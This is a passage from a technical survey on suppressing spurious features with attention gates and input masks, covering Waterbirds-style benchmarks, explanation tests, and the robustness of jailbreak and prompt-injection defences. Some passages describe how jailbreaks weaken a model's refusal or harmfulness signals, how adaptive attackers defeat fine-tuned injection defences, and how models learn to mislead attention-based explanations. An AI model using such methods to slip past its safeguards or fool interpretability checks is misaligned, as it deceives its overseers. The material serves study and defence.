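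A model can also represent a request as harmful without refusing it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) compared a model's internal vectors at the last token of the user's request and at the last template marker after it. At the first position, the vectors for harmful requests that the model accepted mostly resembled those for harmful requests it refused, but at the second they resembled those for harmless requests it accepted.

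Zhao and colleagues tested whether the first signal represents harmfulness by adding a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the internal vectors in the "harmful" direction tended to change the answer from no to yes, while pushing them in the "refusal" direction still tended to produce a no. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal largely intact. A gate could help against these jailbreaks by strengthening the connection between the two signals, which might explain why AttentionSwitch needs so few examples. Obidov and colleagues didn't measure either signal, so this is a conjecture.

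Other attacks weaken the harmfulness signal itself. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined three types of jailbreak on Llama-3.1 and found that two suppressed this signal while the model read the prompt. The signal then reappeared as the model wrote its harmful answer, though more weakly for one of the two. They therefore fine-tuned the model so that the harmfulness and refusal signals occur together in the prompt and in the first 32 tokens of the answer. On Llama-3.1, this reduced the average attack success rate by a factor of 4.7. AttentionSwitch stops scaling at the end of the prompt, so it cannot react to signs of harm that first appear in the answer.

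## How information gets around a gate, and masking the input instead

A gate can block only what passes through it. Information about a misleading background still reaches the output if an earlier layer has copied it elsewhere, if another path carries it, or if the gate doesn't close fully. The choice of what to block can also reveal the background. Removing the background before the main network reads the image prevents some of these leaks, but it requires a way to find the right region to keep.

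### Background that has already spread

Suppose a sparrow's location in an image network has the value −1 and the lake behind it has the value +6, where positive numbers favour "waterbird". An early layer replaces each value with 75% of itself plus 25% of its neighbour. The sparrow's location then holds 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 6 = +0.75. A later gate that closes completely on the lake still passes on this +0.75, and the network classifies the sparrow as a waterbird. If the lake had been set to 0 before the early layer, the sparrow's location would have held −0.75, and the network would have classified it correctly.

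A convolutional layer mixes information only from nearby locations. In a vision transformer, which treats small patches of an image as tokens, every patch can draw on every other patch from the first layer. Aniraj and colleagues included a vision transformer, ViT-B, in the comparison of hard masks described earlier. The table gives accuracy at naming 200 bird species on new backgrounds.

| Network | No mask | Mask after the last stage | Mask on the image |
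|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, only the classifier trained | 66.0 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ViT-B, only the classifier trained | 76.6 | 76.6 | 86.9 |
| ViT-B, all layers trained | 68.4 | 74.8 | 88.8 |

With the rest of the network frozen, the late mask gave the convolutional network most of the benefit of masking the image, but gave the transformer none. Training all layers made the unmasked transformer worse on new backgrounds, probably because it learned more of the link between species and habitat. The late mask reversed only part of that decline.

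In a language model, information spreads from token to token. Suppose a gate stops the answer from reading the word "send" on a web page, but the marker that closes the page can still read it. If the marker picks up 30% of a value of 4, it holds 1.2, which the answer can then read from the marker. A gate on only the answer's attention would leave this path open. The channel gates of Shilov and colleagues have a separate setting for how markers read outside text, so training can close this path as well.

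### Paths around the gate

Suppose two attention heads each add +3 to the "waterbird" score because of the lake, and the sparrow contributes −1. Closing one head lowers the total from +5 to +2, which is still positive, so the network outputs "waterbird".

Skip connections cause the same problem. Each layer of a transformer adds the output of its heads to the token's existing vector. If that vector picked up +2 from the lake in an earlier layer, closing every head in the current layer leaves the +2 in place. Attention U-Net and the ultrasound classifier both had ungated paths like this. Masking the input avoids the problem because every path in the network starts from the masked image.

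### A small weight on a large value

Sigmoid and softmax weights never reach zero, so a large value can still get through. A weight of 0.05 on a value of 20 contributes 1, the same as a weight of 1 on a value of 1. Later layers can also amplify what gets through. If a gate reduces the lake's contribution from +3 to +0.15 and the next layer multiplies its input by 20, the contribution is back at +3.

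Later layers that train together with the gate can learn to amplify the signal in response, while frozen layers can only do so if they happen to amplify it already. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) describes models that learned to give designated words almost no attention while still relying on them.

### A mask that encodes the answer

A hard mask on the input removes the hidden pixels completely, but its shape can still carry information about them. Suppose a selector network receives the whole picture and passes only one pixel to the classifier. It keeps the top left pixel if the picture shows water and the top right pixel if it shows land. Both pixels are the same grey. The classifier can learn that a visible top left pixel means "waterbird", so the water determines the answer even though the mask hides all of it.

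*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports this behaviour in methods that train a selector and a classifier together. On handwritten digits, one such method, L2X, kept a single pixel per image and still classified 96.0% of the images correctly. The pixel's value reveals very little about the digit, but the selector can encode the digit in the pixel's position. A 28 × 28 image has 784 positions, and the selector needs only ten, one for each digit.

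Jethani and colleagues also proved that such codes can be the best solution to the training problem. If the image fully determines the label, there are at least as many pixels as classes, and training penalises every pixel kept, the optimal selector keeps at most one pixel.

To detect a code, the researchers trained a separate classifier, EVAL-X, on images with about half the pixels hidden at random. The random masks are unrelated to the digit, so EVAL-X has to learn from the visible pixels. The researchers then gave EVAL-X the pixels each selector kept.

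| Method | Accuracy with its own classifier | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

With ten digits, 11.4% is close to guessing. INVASE is another method that trains both networks together. The researchers' own remedy is REAL-X. Its classifier learns from random masks, as EVAL-X does, and its selector has to find pixels that help this classifier. The two networks can't develop a shared code because the classifier never learns from the selector's masks.

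The same problem appeared on chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart, present in about half the images. L2X reached 75.0% with its own classifier and 54.0% with EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough to make the diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57.

A selector can also use a feature to choose which other features to pass on, and then omit that feature. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood test for heart injury. Heart imaging might be the best predictor of death when the troponin result is abnormal, while a chest X-ray might be more useful when it is normal. A selector could use the troponin result to select the right scan and then omit the result. In artificial datasets with such a feature, L2X kept it in 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the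 dataset, and REAL-X kept it in every case.

Later work shows the limits of these checks. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports that explanations built to encode a prediction can still pass the EVAL-X test on film reviews. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that a selector that doesn't receive the label can't make the selected features more informative about it, on average, than the full input. That rules out a leak of the label itself, but the selector in the corner example receives only the picture and still passes on information about the water.

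Some information in a mask's shape is harmless. For example, a mask that follows a duck's outline reveals that the bird has a duck's bill, which is a core feature.

### Masking an image in two stages

A model has to locate a bird before it can mask out the rest of the image, and the surrounding context often helps it do so. *Inherently Faithful Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (Aniraj, Dantas et al., 2025) therefore uses two transformers. The first processes the whole image and selects a region, and the second classifies the image using only that region.

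Their method, iFAM, works as follows:

1. The first network divides the image into a chosen number of parts, K, and a background. It learns the parts from class labels, together with general rules about what a part should look like. All classes share the same parts.
2. iFAM assigns each patch wholly to one part or to the background, then merges the parts into a single mask of ones and zeros.
3. The second network starts again from the raw image. In every layer, a hard mask blocks all attention links to or from a background patch, so these patches cannot affect the result.
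4. Both networks train together. The hard mask provides no gradient, so the training uses the soft part weights to work out how to adjust the first network.

During training, iFAM also hides each part at random with a probability of 0.3, so that the classifier doesn't depend on a single part.

The table compares iFAM with PDiscoFormer, the method that supplies its first stage. Used alone, PDiscoFormer applies soft attention to late features. Both use K = 4. The Waterbirds and MetaShift columns show worst-group accuracy, and the last column shows accuracy on the 200 species with new backgrounds. In MetaShift's training photographs, most dogs are outdoors and most cats are indoors, while in its test photographs all the dogs and cats are indoors. Where the researchers report both a frozen and a fully trained network, the table gives the better result.

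| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | 200 species |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 95.8 | 76.8 | 76.6 |
| PDiscoFormer (late soft attention) | 87.4 | 75.5 | 76.0 |
| iFAM | 96.4 | 88.6 | 86.1 |
| Late mask from supplied outlines | 84.0 | – | 76.6 |
| Input mask from supplied outlines | 97.2 | – | 88.8 |

Late masks did no better than no mask, even when they used outlines of the bird. iFAM located the bird without outlines and came within three points of the input mask that used them. This is strong evidence that the depth of the mask matters.

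On Waterbirds, Aniraj and colleagues' best score was 97.0%, only 1.2 points above their fully trained network without a mask, which reached 95.8%. They describe the best score as nearly halving the error, but that is relative to a baseline at 94.0%. All of these networks started from DINOv2, a transformer pre-trained on many unlabelled images, and this pre-training evidently accounts for much of the high scores. The mask helps more on MetaShift and the bird species, where there is more room for improvement.

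The researchers also replaced the hard mask with a soft one in the same place. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 86.3% on MetaShift and from 86.1% to 85.7% on the bird species. Removing the second stage lowered accuracy by 13 and 10 points, respectively. In these tests, background information that had spread through the layers did far more harm than the background that the soft mask let through.

iFAM has to run two networks for each image, which is its main practical cost.

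### AIM's masks on feature maps

*AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) also trains hard masks from class labels alone, but applies them inside the network. It computes the feature maps of a convolutional network, then works backwards from the deepest stage. At each stage, a small network selects which locations to keep, and a classifier predicts the label from only those locations. AIM sums the masked maps to make the final prediction.

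On datasets with strong spurious correlations, a penalty limits the area that the masks leave open. The penalty for one mask is (r − τ)², where r is the share of the area left open and τ is the target share. Training begins with τ = 1, which leaves everything open, and gradually lowers it to 0.35 or 0.25.

The next table shows results for a small ConvNeXt. The first number in each cell is accuracy, measured on the worst group for Waterbirds and on all images for TravelingBirds, another bird dataset in which backgrounds match the species only in training. The second number is the share of a saliency map that falls on the bird.

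| Training | Waterbirds-100 | Waterbirds | TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.6 / 57.2 | 81.6 / 68.3 | 59.5 / 74.4 |
| AIM, two stages, 25% open | 74.0 / 58.0 | 92.7 / 75.0 | 77.4 / 85.0 |
| AIM, two stages, 35% open | 78.1 / 68.5 | 92.3 / 71.7 | 71.0 / 77.7 |
| AIM, three stages, 35% open | 77.1 / 57.2 | 90.7 / 63.0 | 71.5 / 72.6 |

The gains in accuracy are large, but results on Waterbirds-100 vary by several points between runs. The gain on Waterbirds-100 is surprising because its labels don't favour masks that select the bird over masks that select the background. Alshami and colleagues conjecture that a network limited to a few locations will use the features that generalise best. The area limit may also favour a compact bird over a background that fills most of the picture.

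AIM masks feature maps, and a location the mask leaves open may already contain information about the water around it. The masks therefore may not give the "what you see causes what you get" relationship between features and predictions that Alshami and colleagues describe. The last row of the table shows why the method shouldn't be judged by its maps. On Waterbirds, accuracy rose by nine points while the share of the map on the bird fell by five.

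### Letting a small model choose the crops

iFAM and AIM learn where to look from the same skewed data that teaches the shortcut. Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026), in *A^2*, instead take the attention of a pre-trained model as it is. They found that small models are better at this than large ones. The smallest version of DINOv2, with 21 million parameters, placed 82.0% of its last-layer attention inside the box around the bird on Waterbirds. The largest, with 1.1 billion, managed 60.8%. Four other families of models trained on images alone showed broadly the same pattern, but models trained to match images with captions did not.

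The large models attend to the object in their middle or later layers, then attend to it less. In the largest DINOv2 model with register tokens (extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image), the share of attention going to these tokens grew from 41% at layer 32 to 55% at layer 40, while the share on the bird fell by 13 points.

Large models still give a better description of whatever they see, so the method, called Attending on Attention (A²), uses one of each:

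1. The small model reads the image, and A² averages the attention of its last-layer heads into one map.
2. A² places a 64 × 64 square where it captures the most attention, followed by a 32 × 32 square that doesn't overlap it. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the two squares cover about 10% of the area.
3. It enlarges each crop and passes it to the large model.
4. A simple classifier learns to predict the class from the two resulting vectors.

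Only the last step involves training, and it needs class labels but no labels for the spurious feature. The table gives worst-group accuracy for every dataset except MetaShift Animals, for which it gives worst-class accuracy. MetaShift Animals is a new dataset of eight kinds of animal. Spawrious has two versions, which differ in how they pair dog breeds with scenery.

| Method | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many | Waterbirds | Cats and dogs | Animals |
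|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, full image | 77.7 | 52.4 | 92.8 | 76.8 | 75.9 |
| A² | 79.9 | 64.6 | 95.3 | 76.6 | 70.8 |
| iFAM, K = 4 | 80.6 | 71.4 | 96.0 | 72.1 | 68.8 |
| DFR with the large model | 89.9 | 73.9 | 96.4 | 74.2 | 76.6 |

Rammohan and colleagues conclude that pre-trained attention generalises better than trained attention when the test images differ more from the training images. The evidence for this is thin. A² beats iFAM on the last two datasets, but there the large model did as well or better without cropping, and it is about 13 times the size of iFAM's network. DFR, which needs group labels, beats A² on every dataset except the cats and dogs. Adding crops to DFR, with the small model used for both steps, raised its result on the first version of Spawrious from 74.9% to 88.8%.

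To check that the choice of crop matters, Rammohan and colleagues kept the large model and changed how they placed a single 64 × 64 crop on Waterbirds.

| Placement of the crop | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 47.4 |
| Centre of the image | 86.3 |
| Attention of the large model | 89.9 |
| Attention of the small model | 94.4 |
| Centre of a hand-drawn box | 93.8 |

The small model's attention was as useful as a hand-drawn box. But most birds in Waterbirds are near the centre of the image, and a larger 128 × 128 centre crop reached 94.9% without attention. Waterbirds is therefore a poor test of whether a method can find the object.

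Rammohan and colleagues tried to separate the two by testing on the 58 birds farthest from the centre. Worst-group accuracy was 63.6% for the centre crop, 72.7% for A² with the small model in both roles, and 81.8% for iFAM. Because iFAM's accuracy fell more than A²'s from the most central birds to these, they suspect that iFAM relies on the bird being central. But the three figures would fit 7, 8 and 9 correct answers out of 11, so this subset is too small to settle the matter.

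A² fails when the label doesn't describe the most prominent object. On CelebA, the task was to recognise blond hair, but the small model attended to the face or lower body. Worst-group accuracy was 23.3%, compared with 31.1% for the same model on full images. Rammohan and colleagues then trained an adapter of about 3,000 parameters to shift the attention towards the hair, which raised worst-group accuracy to 66.1%.

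### What the guarantee covers

Aniraj and colleagues write of "guaranteeing" that iFAM's second stage cannot use anything outside the mask. If x is the image, g the network that chooses the mask and f the classifier, then

output = f(the part of x that g(x) keeps)

If the mask is fixed, changing a hidden pixel cannot change the output. But g computes the mask from the whole image, so a new background can change the mask and therefore the output. On a set of everyday photographs, replacing backgrounds from the same class with random ones lowered iFAM's accuracy by 2.4 points, compared with 6.0 for the same kind of network without a mask.

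The guarantee doesn't cover whether the mask keeps the right region. On MetaShift, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.6% with four parts to 78.8% with eight, because one of the extra parts had learned to pick out indoor furnishings, which tend to appear with cats. On chest X-rays for collapsed lungs, one part covered the middle of the chest and often included drainage tubes, which patients usually get only after a doctor has diagnosed the collapse.

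A hard mask makes such errors easier to repair. Removing the furnishings part at test time raised accuracy on MetaShift to 81.7%, and also removing patches that fitted their part poorly raised it to 83.0%. On the X-rays, the two steps together raised the AUROC on the hardest cases from 65.9 to 69.0, but lowered the AUROC over all cases by one point. Saab and colleagues reached 72.0 on the hardest cases with hand-drawn boxes. Aniraj and colleagues found the harmful parts by removing one part at a time and measuring performance on the worst group, which requires group labels, though they suggest that a person could also find these parts by looking at a few images.

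Neither input masks nor attention weights can separate a spurious feature from a useful one in the same pixels, such as a digit's ink colour from its shape.

iFAM's mask could encode the class, because its selector and classifier are trained together, as in L2X, and the classifier can tell where the visible patches lie. Sharing parts and randomly hiding them make such a code harder to learn but don't rule it out. If the mask mainly encoded the background, iFAM would do badly on waterbirds on land, so its high worst-group accuracy is evidence against a harmful code on that dataset. A² has less scope for a code because its selector never learns from the labels and its classifier receives crops of fixed sizes without their positions. The adapter for CelebA has less of this protection because it learns from the labels.

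## How to test whether a feature has been suppressed

The common tests for suppression differ in how directly they measure a feature's effect on the model's output. Overlap scores compare a map of the model's attention with the object's position, so they show only where the model attends. Accuracy by group shows how the model behaves when the spurious feature appears without the class it usually accompanies, or the class without the feature. Replacing only the feature and comparing the outputs measures its effect directly. For unsafe inputs, developers also need to test whether an attacker who adapts to the gate can restore the feature's effect.

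### Overlap between a map and the object

The energy pointing game is the score that Rao and colleagues turned into their Energy loss, the share of the positive contributions that falls inside a box around the object. If A_i is the contribution of location i to the score for a class, and m_i is 1 inside the box and 0 outside it, then

score = Σ m_i · max(A_i, 0) / Σ max(A_i, 0)

For attention weights, which are never negative and add up to 1, the score is simply the total weight inside the box.

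An alternative, intersection over union, keeps every location whose contribution exceeds a threshold, then divides the area these locations share with the box by the total area covered by either. Suppose a box covers four locations with contributions of 4, 2, 0 and 0, and two locations outside it contribute 1 each. The pointing game gives 6/8, or 0.75. Intersection over union gives 0.50 with a threshold of 1.5 and 0.33 with a threshold of 0.5, so the result depends on a choice that has nothing to do with the model. The measure also penalises a map for leaving part of the box empty, even if that part shows only water.

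The pointing game needs a baseline. If the box covers 40% of the picture, a map that is equally strong everywhere scores 0.40, so a score of 0.5 means much more for a small bird than for one that fills the frame.

Negative contributions cause a worse problem because the formula ignores them. Suppose a duck contributes +2 to the "waterbird" score and the forest around it contributes −3. The map for "waterbird" gets a perfect 1.0 because all the positive evidence comes from the duck, even though the forest decided the prediction. The map for "landbird" would show the forest clearly. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) advises computing maps for the class that goes with the spurious feature, on images that contain it.

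Even a saliency map that highlights the right area may reveal little about the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites an experiment in which saliency maps could still look plausible after researchers randomised the network's weights. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) notes that attention scores alone can mislead people looking for shortcuts in text classifiers, because redundant information can bias the scores.

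### Accuracy by group

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images of birds, and the background matches the class in 950 of them. A classifier that uses only the background gets those 950 right and the other 50 wrong. Its average accuracy is 95%, but it scores 0% on both groups where the bird and background don't match. A classifier that ignores the background and recognises 90% of the birds in every group has a lower average accuracy, although it is the better model.

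The rare groups are also the hardest to measure. If a model's true accuracy on a group is p and the group has n test images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 50 images and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 63% to 87%. Two methods tested on separate sets of 50 images would have to differ by about 17 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

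Researchers usually test the old and new methods on the same images, which helps because only the images on which the methods disagree affect the comparison. But in a group of 50 images, a gain of two points is a difference of one image. If the new method corrects three of the old method's errors and makes one new error, it gains 4 points, with a standard error of about 4 points. Reducing the standard error of one method's 75% accuracy to one point would take 1,875 images in the group.

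Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of several noisy measurements, so it tends to fall below the true value. If a model's true accuracy is 75% on each of two groups of 50 images, the lower of the two measured accuracies will average about 71.5%. Retraining the model with different random seeds shows how much the results vary between runs, but it doesn't remove the error from a small test set, because every run is tested on the same images.

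The problem is worse in validation sets, which developers use to choose between models. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) made most of their datasets small and heavily skewed to resemble medical data. The rarest groups had 8 training images and 2 validation images each. They report that choosing models and settings became unreliable. This is expected, because a model can score only 0%, 50% or 100% on two images. A model with a true accuracy of 75% would beat one with a true accuracy of 50% about 52% of the time, tie with it 34% and lose 14%.

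Even with enough images, a gap between groups may have causes other than the spurious feature. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, trained a sound classifier on recordings in which birdsong always came with wind. Its recall, averaged over bird clips and all other clips, was 0.889 when the test bird clips had wind and 0.713 when they didn't. But a classifier trained on birdsong without wind also did better on the windy clips (0.845 versus 0.762). The windy recordings were apparently easier in some other way, so reliance on wind may explain only about half of the first classifier's drop. This estimate is rough because the test had only about 50 clips per class.

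### Group labels used to choose the settings

Many methods that claim to need no group labels use them to choose settings, such as when to stop training or how much extra weight to give difficult images. Liu and colleagues measured how much this matters for Just Train Twice and two similar methods: CVaR DRO, which trains on the images with the highest losses, and Learning from Failure, which gives more weight to images that are difficult for a deliberately biased model. The table shows worst-group accuracy when the researchers chose settings by average accuracy on the validation images, which requires no group labels, and when they chose them by worst-group accuracy on those images, which requires group labels.

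| Method | Waterbirds, by average | Waterbirds, by worst group | CelebA, by average | CelebA, by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA when group labels were used to choose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy. Just Train Twice did worse than this when its settings were chosen without group labels.

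It doesn't take many labels, though. When Liu and colleagues cut the Waterbirds validation set to a tenth of its size, or 119 images, Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% accuracy. With half as many images, accuracy fell to 76.0%. On CelebA, 993 images worked as well as the full validation set.

*Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) compares several methods and lists the labels each one requires. On Waterbirds, four methods that use group labels only for validation had reported worst-group accuracies of 89.8% to 93.0%. The paper's own method, PruSC, uses no group labels. It clusters the training images by their internal representations, then removes about half of the network's connections in a way that breaks up the clusters. PruSC reached 82.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 74.9% for ordinary training, and 89.7% on CelebA, close to the best of the four. The other methods'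 results come from their original papers, so small differences mean little, but the gap on Waterbirds suggests that validation labels can raise worst-group accuracy by several points.

A fair count of the labels a gate needs should include every image for which someone had to know the spurious feature, even if the image was used only to choose the settings. Half of DAR's labelled images were used only for that purpose.

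### Replacing the feature

Adebayo and colleagues define a "spurious score" that measures a feature's effect on predictions. They take images that lack the feature and that the model does not assign to the associated class, add the feature, and calculate the share of predictions that switch to that class. For example, if a hospital's tag is correlated with young children in the training data, they would add the tag to radiographs that the model classified as showing older patients. If 180 of 200 predictions switch to the youngest class, the score is 0.90. They counted a model as relying on the feature if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every feature and class they tested.

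*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports a similar test, which added a coloured square to the corner of some training pictures of dogs and then added the same square to test pictures of ships. The more dog pictures had the square in training, the lower the accuracy on ships with the square.

A score based on switched predictions can fall to 0 while the feature still affects the model's output. Suppose the correct class leads by a margin of 2, and the tag shifts the output by 3 towards the wrong class. A gate that halves this shift to 1.5 stops the prediction from switching, so the spurious score for such images falls from 1 to 0. The remaining shift would still switch the prediction on any image with a margin of 1. Recording how much the output changes, as Core Effect Percentage does, avoids this problem.

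Testers should also replace the core feature, because a model that always answers "landbird" is unaffected by changes to either the background or the bird.

The altered image needs to look real because, as Delzer and Bender point out, a network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is highly unpredictable. A duck cut from a lake and pasted into a forest may have a visible edge or the wrong lighting, and the model may react to that instead of the forest. To check for this, testers can paste the same duck onto a different lake. Any change in the output comes from the pasting or from differences between the lakes. Testers can compare this change with the change they see with the forest.

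### Removing the feature

Removal tests delete a feature without putting another in its place. The ERASER benchmark for text classifiers uses two such tests to evaluate explanations that consist of selected words. If p is the probability that the model gives to its original prediction, then

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the selected words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(selected words alone)

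Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being negative. The probability falls to 0.40 when "hate" is removed and to 0.85 when "hate" is the only word left. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.50, and sufficiency is the second, 0.05. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness. Its sufficiency score should be low, despite the name, because the selected words alone should produce nearly the same prediction as the full text.

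Researchers can test suppression by applying the same formulas to the spurious words and looking for the opposite result. Removing those words should hardly change the prediction, and the words alone should not be enough to produce it. Both tests are useful because the first, comprehensiveness, can miss redundant features. If a review has ten exclamation marks and the model reacts fully to a single one, removing nine does not change the prediction.

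The main objection to removal tests is missingness bias. A text with missing words, or a picture with a grey hole, is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the output may change even if the removed part didn't matter. Bolaños and colleagues found a related problem when they silenced the less important parts of their audio clips and had other models describe the rest. The descriptions of applause included "beep", probably because background music that stops abruptly can sound like one.

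ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", tries to address this objection by making the altered inputs familiar to the network. Researchers remove the pixels that an explanation ranks as most important from every training and test image, train a new network on the altered images, and measure how far its accuracy falls. If the explanation found the informative pixels, accuracy should fall further than when they remove random pixels instead.

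ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, which may rely on different features from the original. Suppose a network identifies birds entirely from the background, and researchers remove the background and retrain. The new network can learn to recognise the birds themselves and may lose little accuracy, although the original would have failed without the background. ROAR can therefore help compare explanation methods, but it can't show whether a gate in a particular trained model has suppressed a feature.

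Another response is to train a classifier from the start with random parts of the input hidden, as Jethani and colleagues did with EVAL-X. The classifier then learns to handle gaps, but this tests the original model only if that model was trained the same way. A check that needs less computation is to remove a random area of the same size and see whether the output changes as much. Researchers can also fill the gap with realistic content, which tests the effect of replacing the feature rather than removing it. This is usually better for backgrounds, since any photograph of a bird must have one.

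### Looking for a feature nobody has named

All of these tests require someone to know which feature to examine. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations can reveal a spurious feature that nobody was looking for. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class. The models estimated age from hand radiographs, assessed knee radiographs or named dog breeds. The researchers then compared models that relied on the planted feature with models that didn't, using three types of explanation: maps of important pixels, scores for concepts defined in advance, and lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction.

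When the researchers knew about the tag and tested images that contained it, the maps highlighted it. For hand radiographs, the similarity between these maps and an ideal map marking only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But maps from models that didn't rely on the tag still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a user might wrongly reject a sound model. None of the mapping methods reliably detected the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

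Someone who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning in this case, but their figures are less clear-cut. For three of the four mapping methods, maps from the two kinds of model had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 on hand radiographs, which is weak by the researchers' own guideline. The maps did differ, but a user couldn't tell from the difference alone what was wrong with the model.

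In a more direct test, 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who had not been told about possible spurious features gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the explanations. The explanations raised some doubt but didn't lead these participants to reject the model. Among those who had been told, only the group shown concept scores rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

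Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain useful information that people can't see. They trained 100 models with each planted feature and 100 without it, all on simple images of shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell from an explanation whether its model had the feature, and tested it on models it had not seen. On one of their datasets, it was right 72% to 83% of the time with pixel maps and 80% to 89% with lists of influential images, compared with 50% for guessing. However, training the classifier required knowing the planted feature, so the result doesn't show that a developer could find an unknown feature this way.

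Bolaños and colleagues tried to put such information into words. Their method has four steps:

1. It masks short pieces of a clip and measures how the classifier's output changes.
2. It silences everything except the most important 10% of the clip.
3. Six audio-language models describe what remains.
4. A language model summarises the descriptions of 30 clips per class into a few concepts, and keeps those found with at least three of the six audio models.

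In a test on five pairs of sounds, the classifiers had learned a shortcut for four. The method correctly identified laughter as a shortcut for applause, male speech for cars and speech for liquids, but for birds and wind it found only a "continuous sound". It didn't list the paired sound for the fifth pair, or for any classifier trained without the pairing. These results are better than the earlier ones with pixel maps, but the test was small and used strong planted correlations, and a person still has to recognise that laughter is a poor reason to detect applause. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the method also listed "explosion", which could send a developer looking for a problem that isn't there.

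Other automated searches are less encouraging. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy, which clusters maps from many images to find the different ways a model reaches its predictions. It performed poorly on complex features and very small groups, the cases where developers most need help. *Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are well suited to discovering unknown concepts, including spurious correlations, but does not test this use on a gate.

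### Testing against an attacker who adapts

When the feature to suppress is a spurious background, a test set can be a fair sample of the images the model will meet. Planted instructions can't be tested this way, because a fixed test measures how often texts written in advance work, and an attacker needs only one text that works against this particular model.

In the InjecAgent tests above, Shilov and colleagues found that none of the fixed injections worked on the undefended GPT-OSS-20B, while the best adaptive attacker succeeded 97% of the time. The fixed test didn't include the kind of text that works. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because with no successes in 100 test cases, the true success rate of similar texts could only be as high as about 3%.

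The result of an adaptive test also depends on which model the attacker was trained on. An attacker trained on the undefended GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 27% of the time against the version fine-tuned with SecAlign, while one trained on the fine-tuned version succeeded 85% of the time. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 4% and 82%. A developer who reused attacks made for the undefended model would have greatly overestimated the defence.

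Testers should train an attacker on the defended model, also try attackers trained on other models, and report the highest success rate. That rate is only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. They should also report how often each attacker succeeded during its own training, since an attacker that rarely succeeded may have learned too little.

### Measuring what the defence costs

A low attack success rate may only mean that the model has stopped using its tools or refuses almost everything, as happened with some of the defences above. For an assistant with tools, testers should measure how many tasks it completes with and without an attack, and include tasks that depend on information in the outside text.

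These tests also need varied prompts. Without worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.3-70B scored 84.5% on MMLU both before and after SecAlign's fine-tuning. Testing only with such prompts would have missed the large loss reported above, which appeared only when the prompt included worked examples.

For jailbreak defences, testers also have to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The test should include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, like those in XSTest, since ordinary questions may not trigger the defence. Small increases in over-refusal can matter a lot because most requests are harmless. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a defence raises the refusal rate from 70% to 95% for harmful requests and from 1% to 3% for harmless ones. It would stop two or three more harmful requests and refuse about 200 more harmless ones.

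## Do attention weights explain a classifier's prediction?

A model computes its attention weights for every input anyway, so inspecting them takes less work than replacing a background or training an attacker. Developers therefore often display them as a heat map and treat the brightest words or image patches as the reasons for a prediction. Since 2019, researchers have disputed whether this is justified, at first mostly in experiments on text classifiers.

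### Different weights, same output

If two tokens have the same value vector, the output depends only on their combined weight. Suppose "awful" and "terrible" both have the value (−2, 1) and share 80% of the attention. They contribute 0.8 × (−2, 1) = (−1.6, 0.8) whether the split is 0.7 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.7, but the two heat maps would highlight different words.

The values don't have to be identical. If the weights a_i change by amounts δ_i, the output Σ a_i v_i stays the same and the weights still add up to 1 whenever

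Σ δ_i v_i = 0 and Σ δ_i = 0

The table shows this for three words whose values are single numbers.

| Word | Value | Weights A | Weights B | Weights C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Second | 2 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Third | 3 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Output | | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

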